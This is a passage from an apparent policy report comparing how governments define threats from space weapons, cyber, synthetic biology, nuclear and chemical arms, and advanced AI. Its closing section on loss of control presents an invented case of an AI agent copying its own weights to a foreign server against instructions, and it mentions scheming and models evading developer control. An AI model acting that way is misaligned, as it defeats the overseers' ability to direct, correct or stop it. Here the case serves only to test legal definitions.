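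Some cases are still hard to classify. Harrison classifies orbiting missile interceptors as space to space, but an orbiting laser that shoots at the same missile as space to Earth. Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether anything in the middle row has happened. In 2018 France accused Russia of moving a satellite close to a French one to intercept military communications, and a test of an orbiting jammer might look similar.

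Harrison concluded that, by many definitions, space had already been weaponised. He observed that nations use such terms differently, "often to suit their own geopolitical agendas" (Air & Space Forces Magazine), and put the odds of a widely accepted treaty definition at "slim to none" (Air Force Times).

### The Russian and Chinese draft treaty

Russia and China have proposed a treaty, known to diplomats as the PPWT, to keep weapons out of space. They outlined it in 2002, in the same month that the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had banned missile interceptors in space. They submitted a full draft in 2008 and a revised one in 2014.

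The 2008 draft covers any device placed in space and "specially produced or converted" to destroy, damage or disrupt the normal working of things in space, on Earth or in the atmosphere. Arms Control Wonk's *What is a Space Weapon?* (2010), by the arms control expert Michael Krepon, quotes this wording and the rule for "placed". A device counts as placed if it orbits the Earth at least once, follows part of an orbit before leaving it, or stays permanently in space. The rule about part of an orbit would have covered the Soviet system that McNamara described. The 2014 draft dropped the word "specially" and a definition of outer space as everything above roughly 100 kilometres.

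The phrase "produced or converted" makes an object's status as a weapon depend on its purpose, as the general purpose criterion does for biological weapons. A satellite built to refuel others is not a weapon under this definition until someone converts it into one. New software might be enough to convert it, and people outside the control room might not know.

Krepon compared the draft with two definitions by individual experts. Philip Baines, a Canadian diplomat, proposed defining a space weapon as a device "specially designed or modified" to injure or kill people, irreparably damage or destroy an object, or make a place unusable. Theresa Hitchens, who worked at the UN's disarmament research institute, proposed defining space weapons as destructive systems that operate in space after being launched directly from Earth or parked in orbit. The table applies all three definitions to the same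 four systems.

| System | Russia and China, 2008 | Baines | Hitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-launched anti-satellite missile | No | Yes | Yes |
| Missile interceptor in orbit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jammer in orbit | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Repair satellite with a robotic arm | Only if converted | Only if modified | Unclear |

Only the Russian and Chinese definition leaves out ground-launched missiles. China had used one to destroy an old weather satellite thirteen months before the two governments submitted the definition, creating an estimated 35,000 pieces of debris. The definition does cover interceptors in orbit, which American planners wanted for missile defence. Ford regards this difference as deliberate.

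China and Russia reply that a separate article bans the use of force against other countries' satellites, whatever the attacker uses. This is a fair answer about attacks, but a state could still build, test and store as many ground-launched missiles as it liked.

The United States also objects that the draft leaves verification to a possible later protocol. Britt reports that no country has the equipment to inspect satellites in orbit. The PAXSAT A study suggested that four surveillance satellites could be used to identify another satellite's purpose, but only if they could get near it and its shape revealed its function. This is the one place where ignorance matters a good deal, because although engineers understand how to attack a satellite, a government may not know what a particular foreign satellite can do.

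Verification can't be the whole explanation, though. In 1972 the United States accepted a ban on biological weapons that had no inspectors, after it had given up its own programme. It later learned that the Soviet Union had cheated, which gave it reasonable grounds to be stricter about space. But the United States also had more to give up in space.

A failed European proposal is better evidence of conflicting interests. From 2008 the European Union promoted a voluntary code of conduct with no legal force, which did not depend on a definition of a space weapon. Its signatories would refrain from damaging space objects unless the damage was justified. According to Reitmann's *The History of PAROS* (2025), the Obama administration declined to sign it in 2012 under pressure from senators who feared any limit on American military capabilities in space. China and Russia also opposed it, although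 their own draft treaty contained a similar promise. They complained, among other things, that the Europeans were working outside the formal UN framework. The consultations ended in 2015 without agreement.

### Ford's argument and the case for defining behaviour

Ford argues that no good definition of a space weapon is possible. A broad one would ban technology that civilians and scientists need, while a narrow one would miss whole categories of weapons, and some definitions would do both. He compares a satellite to the human hand, which can use tools but can also make an effective fist, and asks how anyone would ban possessing a "hand weapon". He also sees no way to verify a ban, because any country that can launch a satellite has some ability to destroy one.

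Ford represented a government that did not want the treaty, which is a reason to check his argument carefully but not to dismiss it. Krepon, who spent decades promoting restraint in space, also thought nobody had produced a satisfactory definition, himself included. But he drew a different lesson, writing that "how nations act in space matters far more" than how they define weapons. He wanted to start with a norm against using satellites for target practice.

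Ford's paper supports this case. He argues that nobody can define a space weapon, but then accuses Russia of putting one in orbit. In October 2017 the Russian satellite Cosmos 2521, which had shown that it could manoeuvre around another satellite, released an object at about 250 kilometres an hour. Ford identified the weapon by what it did, and later recommended notifications, information sharing and agreed norms.

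Britain took up this approach at the UN in 2020, and a working group discussed "responsible behaviours" in 2022 and 2023. According to Reitmann, some states objected that the phrase had no fixed meaning and that powerful countries could apply it to suit themselves. Others thought that regulating behaviour would permit weapons so long as nobody misused them. A few states blocked a consensus report.

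A rule about behaviour can be just as vague as a rule about objects. In 2024 a UN group of 24 government experts included keeping an "adequate distance" from other countries' satellites in a list of possible elements of a treaty. Two officials could disagree about whether five kilometres was adequate. If the rule instead required a day's notice before any approach within 50 kilometres, they would need only tracking data to agree. Choosing a good number would take technical work because safe distances vary with the orbit, but the larger problem is that a state that inspects or shadows foreign satellites may not want a number.

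### The 2022 test pledge

One act that proved easy to define was the destructive testing of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which are launched from Earth to hit a satellite. On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct such tests. Five months earlier Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites in a test of this kind, creating more than 1,500 pieces of debris that were still causing tens of thousands of close approaches to other satellites months later.

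Britt explains that a test in which a missile destroys a satellite is easy to define because it is clear when one happens, how it happens and where it comes from. Nobody has to judge what a satellite was built for or what its owner intended. Two officials with the same radar data would both see the missile rise and the satellite break up.

The precision comes from leaving things out, and each word of the pledge does some of this work.

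| Word | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| "Destructive" | A test in which the missile flies past its target or aims at an empty point in space |
| "Direct-ascent" | Weapons that attack from orbit |
| "Missile" | Lasers, jammers and cyber attacks |
| "Testing" | Building and storing the missiles, and firing them in a war |

Russia's test flight of a direct-ascent missile in April 2020 would not have broken the pledge because it destroyed nothing. The pledge also sets no penalty for violations, and Britt doubts that a ban without one would have much influence.

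In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling on all states to make the same commitment. Of the four countries that had destroyed satellites with such missiles, only the United States voted in favour; Russia and China voted against, and India abstained. Reitmann counts 38 countries that have joined the pledge, including France and Japan, which could probably build the missiles.

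The vote is fairly strong evidence that interests can block a commitment even when its definition is clear. The United States also stood to gain from the pledge, because it depends heavily on satellites that debris could hit. Critics called the pledge "low-hanging fruit" because American forces, which had last destroyed a satellite in 2008, already had confidence in their missiles. Russia and China may have sincerely thought the pledge too narrow, since critics also asked why it ignored weapons in orbit and the use of missiles in war. But states that wanted a broader ban could have supported this one as a first step. Brazil and Pakistan have suggested that norms might serve as such a step.

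### Weapons in orbit by late 2026

The treaty's clearest rule is also under strain. In February 2024 the White House confirmed that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon, and American officials later said it would carry a nuclear device. A nuclear explosion in low orbit could disable many countries' satellites, probably including Russia's own. President Putin denied that Russia intended to put nuclear weapons in space.

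Putting a nuclear weapon in orbit would plainly break the Outer Space Treaty, but the treaty does not forbid developing one. In April 2024 the United States and Japan asked the Security Council to reaffirm the ban and to urge states not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed the resolution. Russia argued that the Council should call for a ban on all weapons in space; it did not dispute what counts as a nuclear weapon. Russia's own draft the next month received seven votes for and seven against.

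A new UN working group, due to make recommendations by 2028, has tried to bring the two approaches together. Its members spent their first meetings in 2025 arguing about the agenda, because Russia wanted to discuss only a legally binding treaty. That July they agreed to consider binding rules and voluntary measures on separate tracks. The second year of talks produced very little, according to Newsroom America's *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (2026).

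As in cyber, the United States has described its own military operations in space in more detail than the acts it would treat as a threat. In April 2025 the US Space Force published a planning guide that divides offensive operations into strikes on satellites in orbit, interference with the links between satellites and their users, and strikes on ground sites. Planners can tell these apart without defining a space weapon.

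The United States also wants weapons that the Russian and Chinese draft would ban. Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defence programme, includes interceptors in orbit. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026) describes them as satellites designed to ram ballistic missiles while their engines are still burning. The system could need thousands of them (Scoles, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, 2026). The Space Force has chosen companies to build prototypes and plans flight demonstrations in 2027 (Jamison, *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*, 2026).

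China seems to have tested such a weapon first. In October 2026 it fired an interceptor from an orbiting satellite, apparently at a missile launched from Earth, and it is unclear whether the attempt worked. The draft treaty that China helped to write would almost certainly have banned the device. China has never joined Russia's pledge not to be the first to put weapons in space. *China's recent space test adds to orbital weapon drumbeat* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the United States had disclosed about a month before the test that it had weapons in orbit too. The Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, later confirmed that the United States had tested weapons in space but would not say what kind. His refusal may reflect strategic ambiguity or ordinary secrecy.

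*New Details On China’s Orbital Missile Interceptor Test* (Altman, 2026) reports that Admiral Sam Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, said the Chinese test was "the first time ever" that a weapon had been used from space. Yet Ford had accused Russia of firing a projectile from a satellite in 2017, and a Soviet space station had fired a cannon in 1975. Paparo may have meant the first attempt to hit a missile from orbit. If not, two senior American officials looked at much the same history and disagreed about when someone first fired a weapon in space.

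## Comparing the three histories: how long it took and what brought precision

For each field, the table runs from the first official American warning in that field's history to the first definition that carried an order, duty or promise and that two officials could probably apply in the same way.

| Field | First official warning | First operational definition | Years between | What came just before | Still undefined in late 2026 |
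|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | September 1984: President Reagan's directive on computer security | January 2009: "degrade", "disrupt" and "destroy" in Strategic Command's lexicon | 24 | Plans to use cyber weapons routinely | An act of war |
| Synthetic biology | November 2003: the CIA's paper on engineered agents | March 2012: the policy covering 15 agents and seven effects | 8 | The dispute over the H5N1 papers | Which unfamiliar genes are dangerous |
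| Space | November 1967: McNamara's disclosure of a Soviet orbital weapon | April 2022: the American pledge on missile tests | 54 | Russia's test of November 2021 | A space weapon |

In each field, the state first became precise about conduct it could control. American officers wrote the cyber terms for their own operations, the biology policy applied to government-funded research, and the pledge restrains the country that makes it. An official could not use any of these definitions to decide whether an enemy had attacked.

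### How the intervals change

Starting the cyber history with the 1997 commission instead of Reagan's directive shortens the interval from 24 years to 11. If the endpoint must be a public definition of a hostile act that includes the response, the United States has gone 42 years without one.

In biology, a precise definition may have come before the warning. Congress ordered the select agent list in 1996, seven years before the CIA published its paper. But if the definition has to cover unfamiliar engineered DNA, there is still none 23 years after the paper. Even 2012 is an early date to choose, since institutions applied that year's policy differently.

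The space interval varies most depending on the starting event. Counted from McNamara's disclosure, it could be negative, because the Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit had taken effect a month earlier. Counted from China's destruction of a satellite in 2007, it is 15 years.

These changes overturn any ranking of the fields by speed. Almost any definition follows some alarming event, so there is good evidence that the event caused the definition only if the drafters responded to it in the text, as they did when they put bird flu on the 2012 list.

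### Scoring the four explanations

The four explanations make different predictions about when precision should come, who should write the definition and how it should read.

| Explanation | Timing | Authors | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little is known | Soon after new cases or better measurements | Scientists and technical analysts | Provisional, with a list of missing facts |
| Vagueness deters | Early in secret, late or never in public | Presidents and defence officials | Clear about who decides, silent about the threshold |
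| Vagueness serves agencies and coalitions | When the partners have to divide money or work | Whoever expects to gain | Loose wherever the partners disagree |
| Institutions use old categories | Early, but for an older threat | The staff who handled that threat | Familiar terms and measures |

The scores below are judgements.

| Explanation | Cyber | Synthetic biology | Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little is known | Weak | Strong for unfamiliar genes, weak elsewhere | Weak, except for inspecting satellites |
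| Vagueness deters | Fair for acts of war | None | Slight |
| Vagueness serves agencies and coalitions | Fair | Fair | Strong, if it extends to states |
| Institutions use old categories | Mixed | Strong | Weak |

Ignorance explains vague definitions best in biology, where screening systems often could not classify a gene that nobody understood. But it does not explain why the 2026 research policy puts no number on a "substantial risk". In cyber and space, engineers generally understood the danger years before officials wrote anything precise about it.

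Deterrence explains the vagueness fairly well only in the cyber case, where the United States refused to define a cyber act of war. PPD-20 also fits this explanation, since its secret text was more exact about responses than the public texts were. But no official in the biology debates seems to have defended a vague rule as a way to deter an enemy.

The coalition explanation fits space very well if it is extended from agencies to states, because each power resisted the definitions that would have restricted it most. This fit is weaker evidence for the explanation than it seems, though, because self-interest can explain a wish for precision as easily as a wish for vagueness. DNA manufacturers, for example, asked for binding rules because such rules would also bind their competitors.

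Old categories explain why biology had exact lists of known germs but no good way to describe new ones. The evidence for this explanation in cyber is mixed. Officials expected physical damage and were surprised by leaked emails, but the munitions specialists behind the lexicon noticed that their old terms did not fit.

### Orders, duties and promises

Officials become precise when someone has to carry out an order, meet a legal duty or verify a promise. This simpler pattern accounts for the timing better than any of the four explanations. Officials also tend to define what the people doing this work can count or see. The lexicon uses percentages and hours, the 2012 policy named its agents, and radar operators can watch a satellite break up. None of the three requires anyone to judge an enemy's intentions.

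A duty makes precision more likely, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. The *Tallinn Manual* sets out a fairly exact test for a cyber attack, although no state had to apply it. The 2026 biology policy imposes a duty and carries a severe penalty, yet its wording is looser than that of the 2012 policy.

Part of the reason may be how much work each approach takes. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules versus Standards*, argues that precise rules typically take more work to create, while vague standards tend to take more work to interpret and apply. Suppose a rule takes 1,000 hours to write and one hour to apply to each case, while a standard takes 100 hours to write and ten to apply. The rule takes less time in total only if there are more than 100 cases.

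This fits the cyber record quite well, since planners use the term "degrade" far more often than a president has to decide whether something is an act of war. It may also help explain the biology policy, because officials do the work of writing it but researchers do most of the work of interpreting it.

Two older technologies offer a further check, because both have precise definitions that inspectors use.

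### The nuclear "significant quantity"

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that they are not diverting material from peaceful uses to bombs. The model agreement for these inspections, written in 1970 and 1971, aims at the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material.

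Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, points out that the agreement did not define either phrase. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024), in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, attribute the lack of technical precision in parts of the text to compromises between the negotiators. An expert group then worked on the terms for several years and proposed numbers in 1977.

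A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material that might be enough for a state to make a bomb. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The meaning of "timely" depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. The experts' estimates ranged from seven to ten days for plutonium metal to about a year for natural uranium.

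Ignorance does not explain the six-year wait, because the IAEA took the underlying amounts from a UN report published in 1967, before the treaty existed. The main change in the 1970s was that large nuclear industries came under inspection, so the agency had to decide how often to visit each plant and what to look for. It acknowledged that its targets "cannot be deduced from physical or technical axioms" and were partly a matter of policy.

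The inspectors also adjusted their targets to what they could measure. Suppose a plant reprocesses 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year, and about 1 per cent of it, or 800 kilograms, is plutonium. A measurement error of 1 per cent would then be 8 kilograms, which is one significant quantity. At a plant ten times the size, the same percentage error would be ten significant quantities. By the early 1980s, the IAEA had set targets as high as five significant quantities at a few plants that handled low-enriched uranium, which a state would have to process further before it could make a bomb.

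A larger gap lay outside the plants. According to Bytchkov and Carlson, inspectors before 1991 checked the material a state had declared but did not try to establish whether the declaration was complete. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme that year exposed the weakness. Iraq could do a great deal that the definition did not cover, as could the saboteur 600 metres from the cable.

The number may be wrong. Cochran reports that his organisation, the Natural Resources Defense Council, wants the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium cut to about an eighth. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) reports that the US Energy Department uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. Moore estimates that adopting the lower figure would require the IAEA to inspect about twice as often, which makes the change politically difficult for an agency short of money.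 So a precise definition can stay in use despite doubts about its accuracy because people have built budgets and routines around it.

Even here, what happens after a violation is only partly settled. The IAEA's governing board must report the violation to the UN Security Council, but the agency observed that states are "very reluctant to specify in advance the sanctions" they would impose. American officials have shown the same reluctance about cyber attacks.

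### The chemical schedules

Armies used chemical weapons on a large scale in the First World War, and governments banned their use in 1925, but the ban did not settle which chemicals it covered. Bernauer (1990), in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, traces a dispute over tear gas and herbicides from 1930 to the Vietnam War, in which American forces used both. In 1969 the UN General Assembly adopted a definition broad enough to include them, by 80 votes to 3 with 36 abstentions. The United States voted against it, so here, as in space, a state that would lose by a definition rejected it.

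The UN's disarmament negotiators in Geneva took up chemical and biological weapons together in the late 1960s but agreed in 1971 to deal with biological weapons first, which created something close to an experiment. Western governments thought biological weapons had little military value because their effects were hard to predict, so they accepted a treaty without inspectors. They thought chemical weapons were more useful and insisted on inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors, includes lists of chemicals, while the Biological Weapons Convention still has no list of agents.

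Bernauer doubts this official reasoning, since armed forces that wanted to keep their chemical weapons had a motive to demand inspections the Soviet Union would refuse. If he is right, the demand for verification helped delay the treaty and later made it precise.

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines its weapons mainly by purpose, as the biological treaty does. But an inspector visiting a pesticide factory needs something more specific to look for. In 1985 Sweden proposed sorting chemicals into three groups by the risk they posed, and the negotiators adopted the basic idea the next year. They made faster progress after the Soviet Union and its allies accepted mandatory inspections in 1987. In 1988 and 1989, many governments held trial inspections at their own chemical plants and found that it could be hard to identify which part of a multi-purpose plant to inspect.

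The chemical weapons negotiations lasted 24 years, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Chemical weapons*, and ended with an agreed text in 1992. Much of the delay came from disagreement over inspections rather than uncertainty about which gases were lethal.

The result was three lists, called schedules. The *Annex on Chemicals* from the OPCW, which carries out the inspections, gives the criteria. Schedule 1 is for the most dangerous chemicals, which have little or no peaceful use, while Schedule 3 includes chemicals that industry may produce in large amounts. A British site must declare its Schedule 3 chemicals only above 30 tonnes, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). Two officials with the same production records would therefore agree on whether the site had to declare them.

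The annex also states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The schedules determine what inspectors monitor, so a government that fills shells with an unlisted poison still breaks the treaty. This deals with the fear that a list would leave something out, which held back lists in the biological weapons talks.

Biologists could not simply copy the arrangement, because nobody has a standard way to measure the danger of an unfamiliar gene. The chemical negotiators had a fairly standard measure, the dose that kills half of a group of test animals. The problem in space is different, since inspectors can visit a chemical plant that also makes pesticides but can't board a satellite in orbit. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that dual use obstructs arms control by affecting the information available to states, and not simply because a technology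 has civilian uses.

### What the comparison cannot settle

Cyber, synthetic biology and space are all well-known cases in which the warnings lasted. A fair sample would also include technologies that alarmed officials briefly and then dropped out of their speeches, perhaps before anyone needed a definition. The nuclear and chemical cases have the opposite bias, since this report includes them because inspectors had exact definitions. They can show how precision came about but not how often it does.

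Most of the evidence is American, and much of the record may still be secret. *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997) notes that a detailed American review of how negotiators wrote the nuclear inspection agreement was finished in 1984 and stayed classified until 1996. Until then, anyone explaining the agreement's vague wording lacked one of the best sources. Any of the intervals in the first table could also be shorter than listed if an earlier definition was kept secret.

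The causes also tend to occur together. The anthrax letters of 2001 taught officials about the danger from insiders, frightened Congress into passing a law and brought new money to biodefence. Any of these could have produced the tighter rules that followed. The need to verify a promise may also be more a sign of agreement than a cause of precision, since governments seldom discuss how to count a weapon until they are at least partly willing to limit it.

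Better evidence would help distinguish between the explanations. If CISA's final reporting rule replaces "substantial loss" with a number of hours, the drafting record should show whether the change followed complaints from companies or new data about incidents. A declassified threshold for a cyber act of war would support the deterrence explanation, whereas minutes of officials failing to agree on one would suggest indecision. Supporting the most cynical explanation would still require a case in which an agency rejected a workable definition out of self-interest. If a new team rewrote a definition without any new facts, that would suggest the old team's habits had kept it vague.

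The most useful comparison would be between two countries that suffered similar attacks and knew much the same about them, but only one of which later imposed a reporting duty. If threat definitions became more exact in both countries, knowledge was probably the cause. If they became more exact only in the country with the duty, the need to act would be a much more likely cause.

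## How states define advanced AI risk today

By December 2026, official texts on advanced AI fell roughly into two groups: warnings from intelligence agencies and intergovernmental meetings, which contained few definitions, and laws from California, New York and the European Union, which set thresholds, deadlines and fines.

### Warnings from intelligence and defence officials

In the AI section of the US intelligence agencies' March 2026 Annual Threat Assessment, ODNI (2026) called it essential that "humans maintain control of the machines". It also warned that military and intelligence uses carried a "risk of AI autonomy", which engineers should reduce before broad deployment. The assessment does not explain what losing control would look like.

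Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, went a little further when she presented the assessment to the Senate on 18 March. She warned that machines could "autonomously violate the interests of the American people" in every area of life, according to ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). That would presumably include a drone that fires on American troops without orders, but it might also include a trading program that sells Treasury bonds at a bad moment or a shopping assistant that buys the wrong product. Gabbard set no threshold of harm, assigned nobody to decide which cases qualify, and specified no consequence for those that do. Ten years earlier, as a member of Congress, she had pressed the Pentagon to say whether a particular cyber attack would count as an act of war.

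Neither this annual warning nor the 2016 one about genome editing was the place to set legal duties. But the same assessment is more definite about quantum computing than about AI. It describes a "cryptographically relevant" quantum computer, which no country has built yet, as one that could break the encryption now protecting financial, medical and government information. The agencies could have described an AI danger in a similar way, for example as a system that keeps running after its operator orders it to stop, although encryption offers an easier test because whether a code has been broken is a yes-or-no question.

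Gabbard's one concrete example of an AI threat was an August 2025 data-extortion operation in which hackers used an AI tool against governments, hospitals and religious institutions. People directed that attack, so it fitted the existing category of cyber crime. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) reported that the assessment omitted disinformation, another familiar category.

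Three months later, senior officials from six cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, issued a joint warning about AI and hacking. In the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), they said they expected "frontier" AI models to transform both attack and defence, and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." "Frontier" usually means the most capable models of the day, but the statement does not define it. *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a more specific concern, that these models can find and exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed and scale.

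The vagueness probably does little harm in this case. The officials advised organisations to limit outside connections, install security updates faster, deal with unsupported systems, restrict access and rehearse for incidents. They acknowledged that none of this advice was new. A hospital can install an update without knowing whether a person or a model found the flaw. A specific deadline might still have helped, because managers cannot tell from "faster" whether three weeks is too long.

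The Pentagon has been most precise about its own weapons, as it was with cyber. Its 2023 directive on autonomy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Senior officials must review many such systems before the armed forces develop or field them.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most mental work. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on future AI, including systems that might approach or achieve AGI. The committee is supposed to forecast the technology, follow rivals' progress and recommend policy. The committee can do all this without deciding whether a particular system is AGI, so a test for AGI would have little practical use.

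### Counting computation

The most precise threshold in AI policy is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate this number fairly well. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). The table applies this formula to three invented models and compares the results with the two thresholds that matter most in law.

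| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Above California's 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the model and how it had performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³ operations.

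The order also described dangerous models as ones that could make it much easier for non-experts to build a biological weapon, automate powerful cyber attacks, or evade human control through deception. There was no agreed way to measure these abilities, which is probably why the reporting duty depended on the number of computing operations used in training until the Commerce Department could write a better test.

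President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but California and New York adopted its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. According to Congress Docket, the same figure appears in S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill that would have the federal government test advanced AI. The figure was convenient to reuse once it existed, like the IAEA's 8 kilograms of plutonium.

Two officials with the same training records would agree about which models exceed a threshold for training computation, but those models are not necessarily the dangerous ones. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, and a count of training operations leaves out the improvement many models show when they can work longer on each problem. A small model built for biology could also be more useful to a poisoner than a much larger chatbot. The count is best used to decide which developers have to assess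 their models more carefully.

### Catastrophic and systemic risk in law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts numbers on harm as well as on computation. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

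- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyber attack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they manage such risks. Anyone who has trained a frontier model must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of their annual revenue.

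Officials can count casualties after a disaster, but the law's main duties apply beforehand, when someone has to judge whether a risk is "material". Suppose one expert estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance that a model will help someone kill 200 people in the next year, and another estimates one in a million. A toll of 200 is well above the law's threshold of 50, but the experts could still disagree about whether the risk is material because the law sets no minimum probability.

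New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but later amendments brought the act much closer to California's law. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and a first violation could cost them up to $1 million.

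The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, defines "systemic risk" without a minimum number of deaths, and broadly enough that almost any serious danger could fit. The risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models and have a significant effect on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

The EU's AI Act is precise about which providers must address systemic risk. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations poses such a risk, and the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The provider can contest this, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. Providers of models in this category must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

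A voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts and published in July 2025, shows companies how to comply with the AI Act. It names four systemic risks that every signatory has to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The deadline for a first report is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cyber security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. The code is more specific than the Act itself, though the word "serious" will cause disputes like those it caused under CIRCIA.

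### Capability thresholds

California and the EU require developers to decide how capable a model must be before it is too dangerous to release without extra protection, and neither specifies that level itself.

A capability threshold is a level of harmful ability at which a developer promises to add safeguards or hold a model back. The developer describes the ability, designs tests that should reveal it and runs them before release. The developer usually leaves a margin for error, since the tests may miss some of what a model can do. If the results come too close to the threshold, the promised safeguards apply.

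Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, a model crosses one threshold if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date keeps the threshold from rising as ordinary tools improve. Trials that compare novices with and without a model can measure this help, but testers must decide how large a difference counts as "meaningful".

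Google DeepMind's February 2025 cyber threshold was numerical, covering models that could cut the cost of a high-impact attack to a tenth or less, for example from $2 million to $200,000. Nobody has reliable data on what cyber attacks cost, so two evaluators might start from very different figures.

Government institutes mostly measure what AI models can do and leave others to decide what the results mean. Britain's AI Security Institute grades hacking tasks by how much experience a person would need to do them. It reported in December 2025 that models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. Newer models have since done better. The institute has no legal power to block a release, so the developer decides whether the results should prevent one.

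In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for biological risk. It had not confirmed that the model had done so, and its policy did not require it to. Officials who say they know too little to act could likewise decide in advance what happens when a test is inconclusive.

The company that profits from a release also writes the threshold, runs many of the tests and can change the wording, which is an obvious weakness. California's SB 53 limits this somewhat. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and the state can fine it for breaking its own rules. But a vague threshold is easier to comply with than a strict one, which gives careful companies a reason to be less exact.

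### What counts as losing control

Loss of control broadly means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Official definitions vary a good deal in how lasting, harmful or deliberate the loss has to be.

British officials have warned about losing control of AI since at least November 2023, when Britain, China and the United States all signed the Bletchley Declaration, which mentioned unintended problems of control. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, raised the possibility of autonomous systems that evade human oversight. Neither statement explained what would count as a loss of control. Some British lawmakers want to ban superintelligent AI as a threat to national security, according to Pinsent Masons. The International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned from independent scientists, comes nearest to a British-backed definition. It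 uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, warned that AI might one day become self-aware, seek external power and try to take control from humans. The second version, released a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles and proposed grading risks by how people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. The framework is guidance, so a developer does not break the law by grading a risk differently from the regulator.

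In Washington, most definitions of advanced AI risk are in bills. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, a bill summary from the office of Representative Brad Sherman, separates AI as a tool people use from AI as a "creature" with its own objectives, and covers only the second. S. 2938 is much broader. It treats a loss-of-control scenario as one kind of "adverse AI incident", along with scheming and threats to critical infrastructure. It also counts a system that merely behaves contrary to its instructions, which on a strict reading would include a chatbot that answers in French after its developer told it to use English.

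An invented case shows how far the definitions differ. An AI agent at an American company copies its own model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to a rented server abroad, against its instructions. Engineers notice two hours later, delete the copy and shut the agent down, and nobody is hurt.

| Text | Does the case count? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | No, because the engineers regained control | Nothing |
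| S. 2938 | Yes, because the agent disobeyed | Nothing unless Congress passes the bill |
| SB 53 | Not as loss of control, which must cause death or injury, but possibly as deception of the developer | A report within 15 days, if it counts |
| EU code of practice | Yes, as a serious security breach | A first report within five days |
| China's framework | Unclear | No fixed duty |

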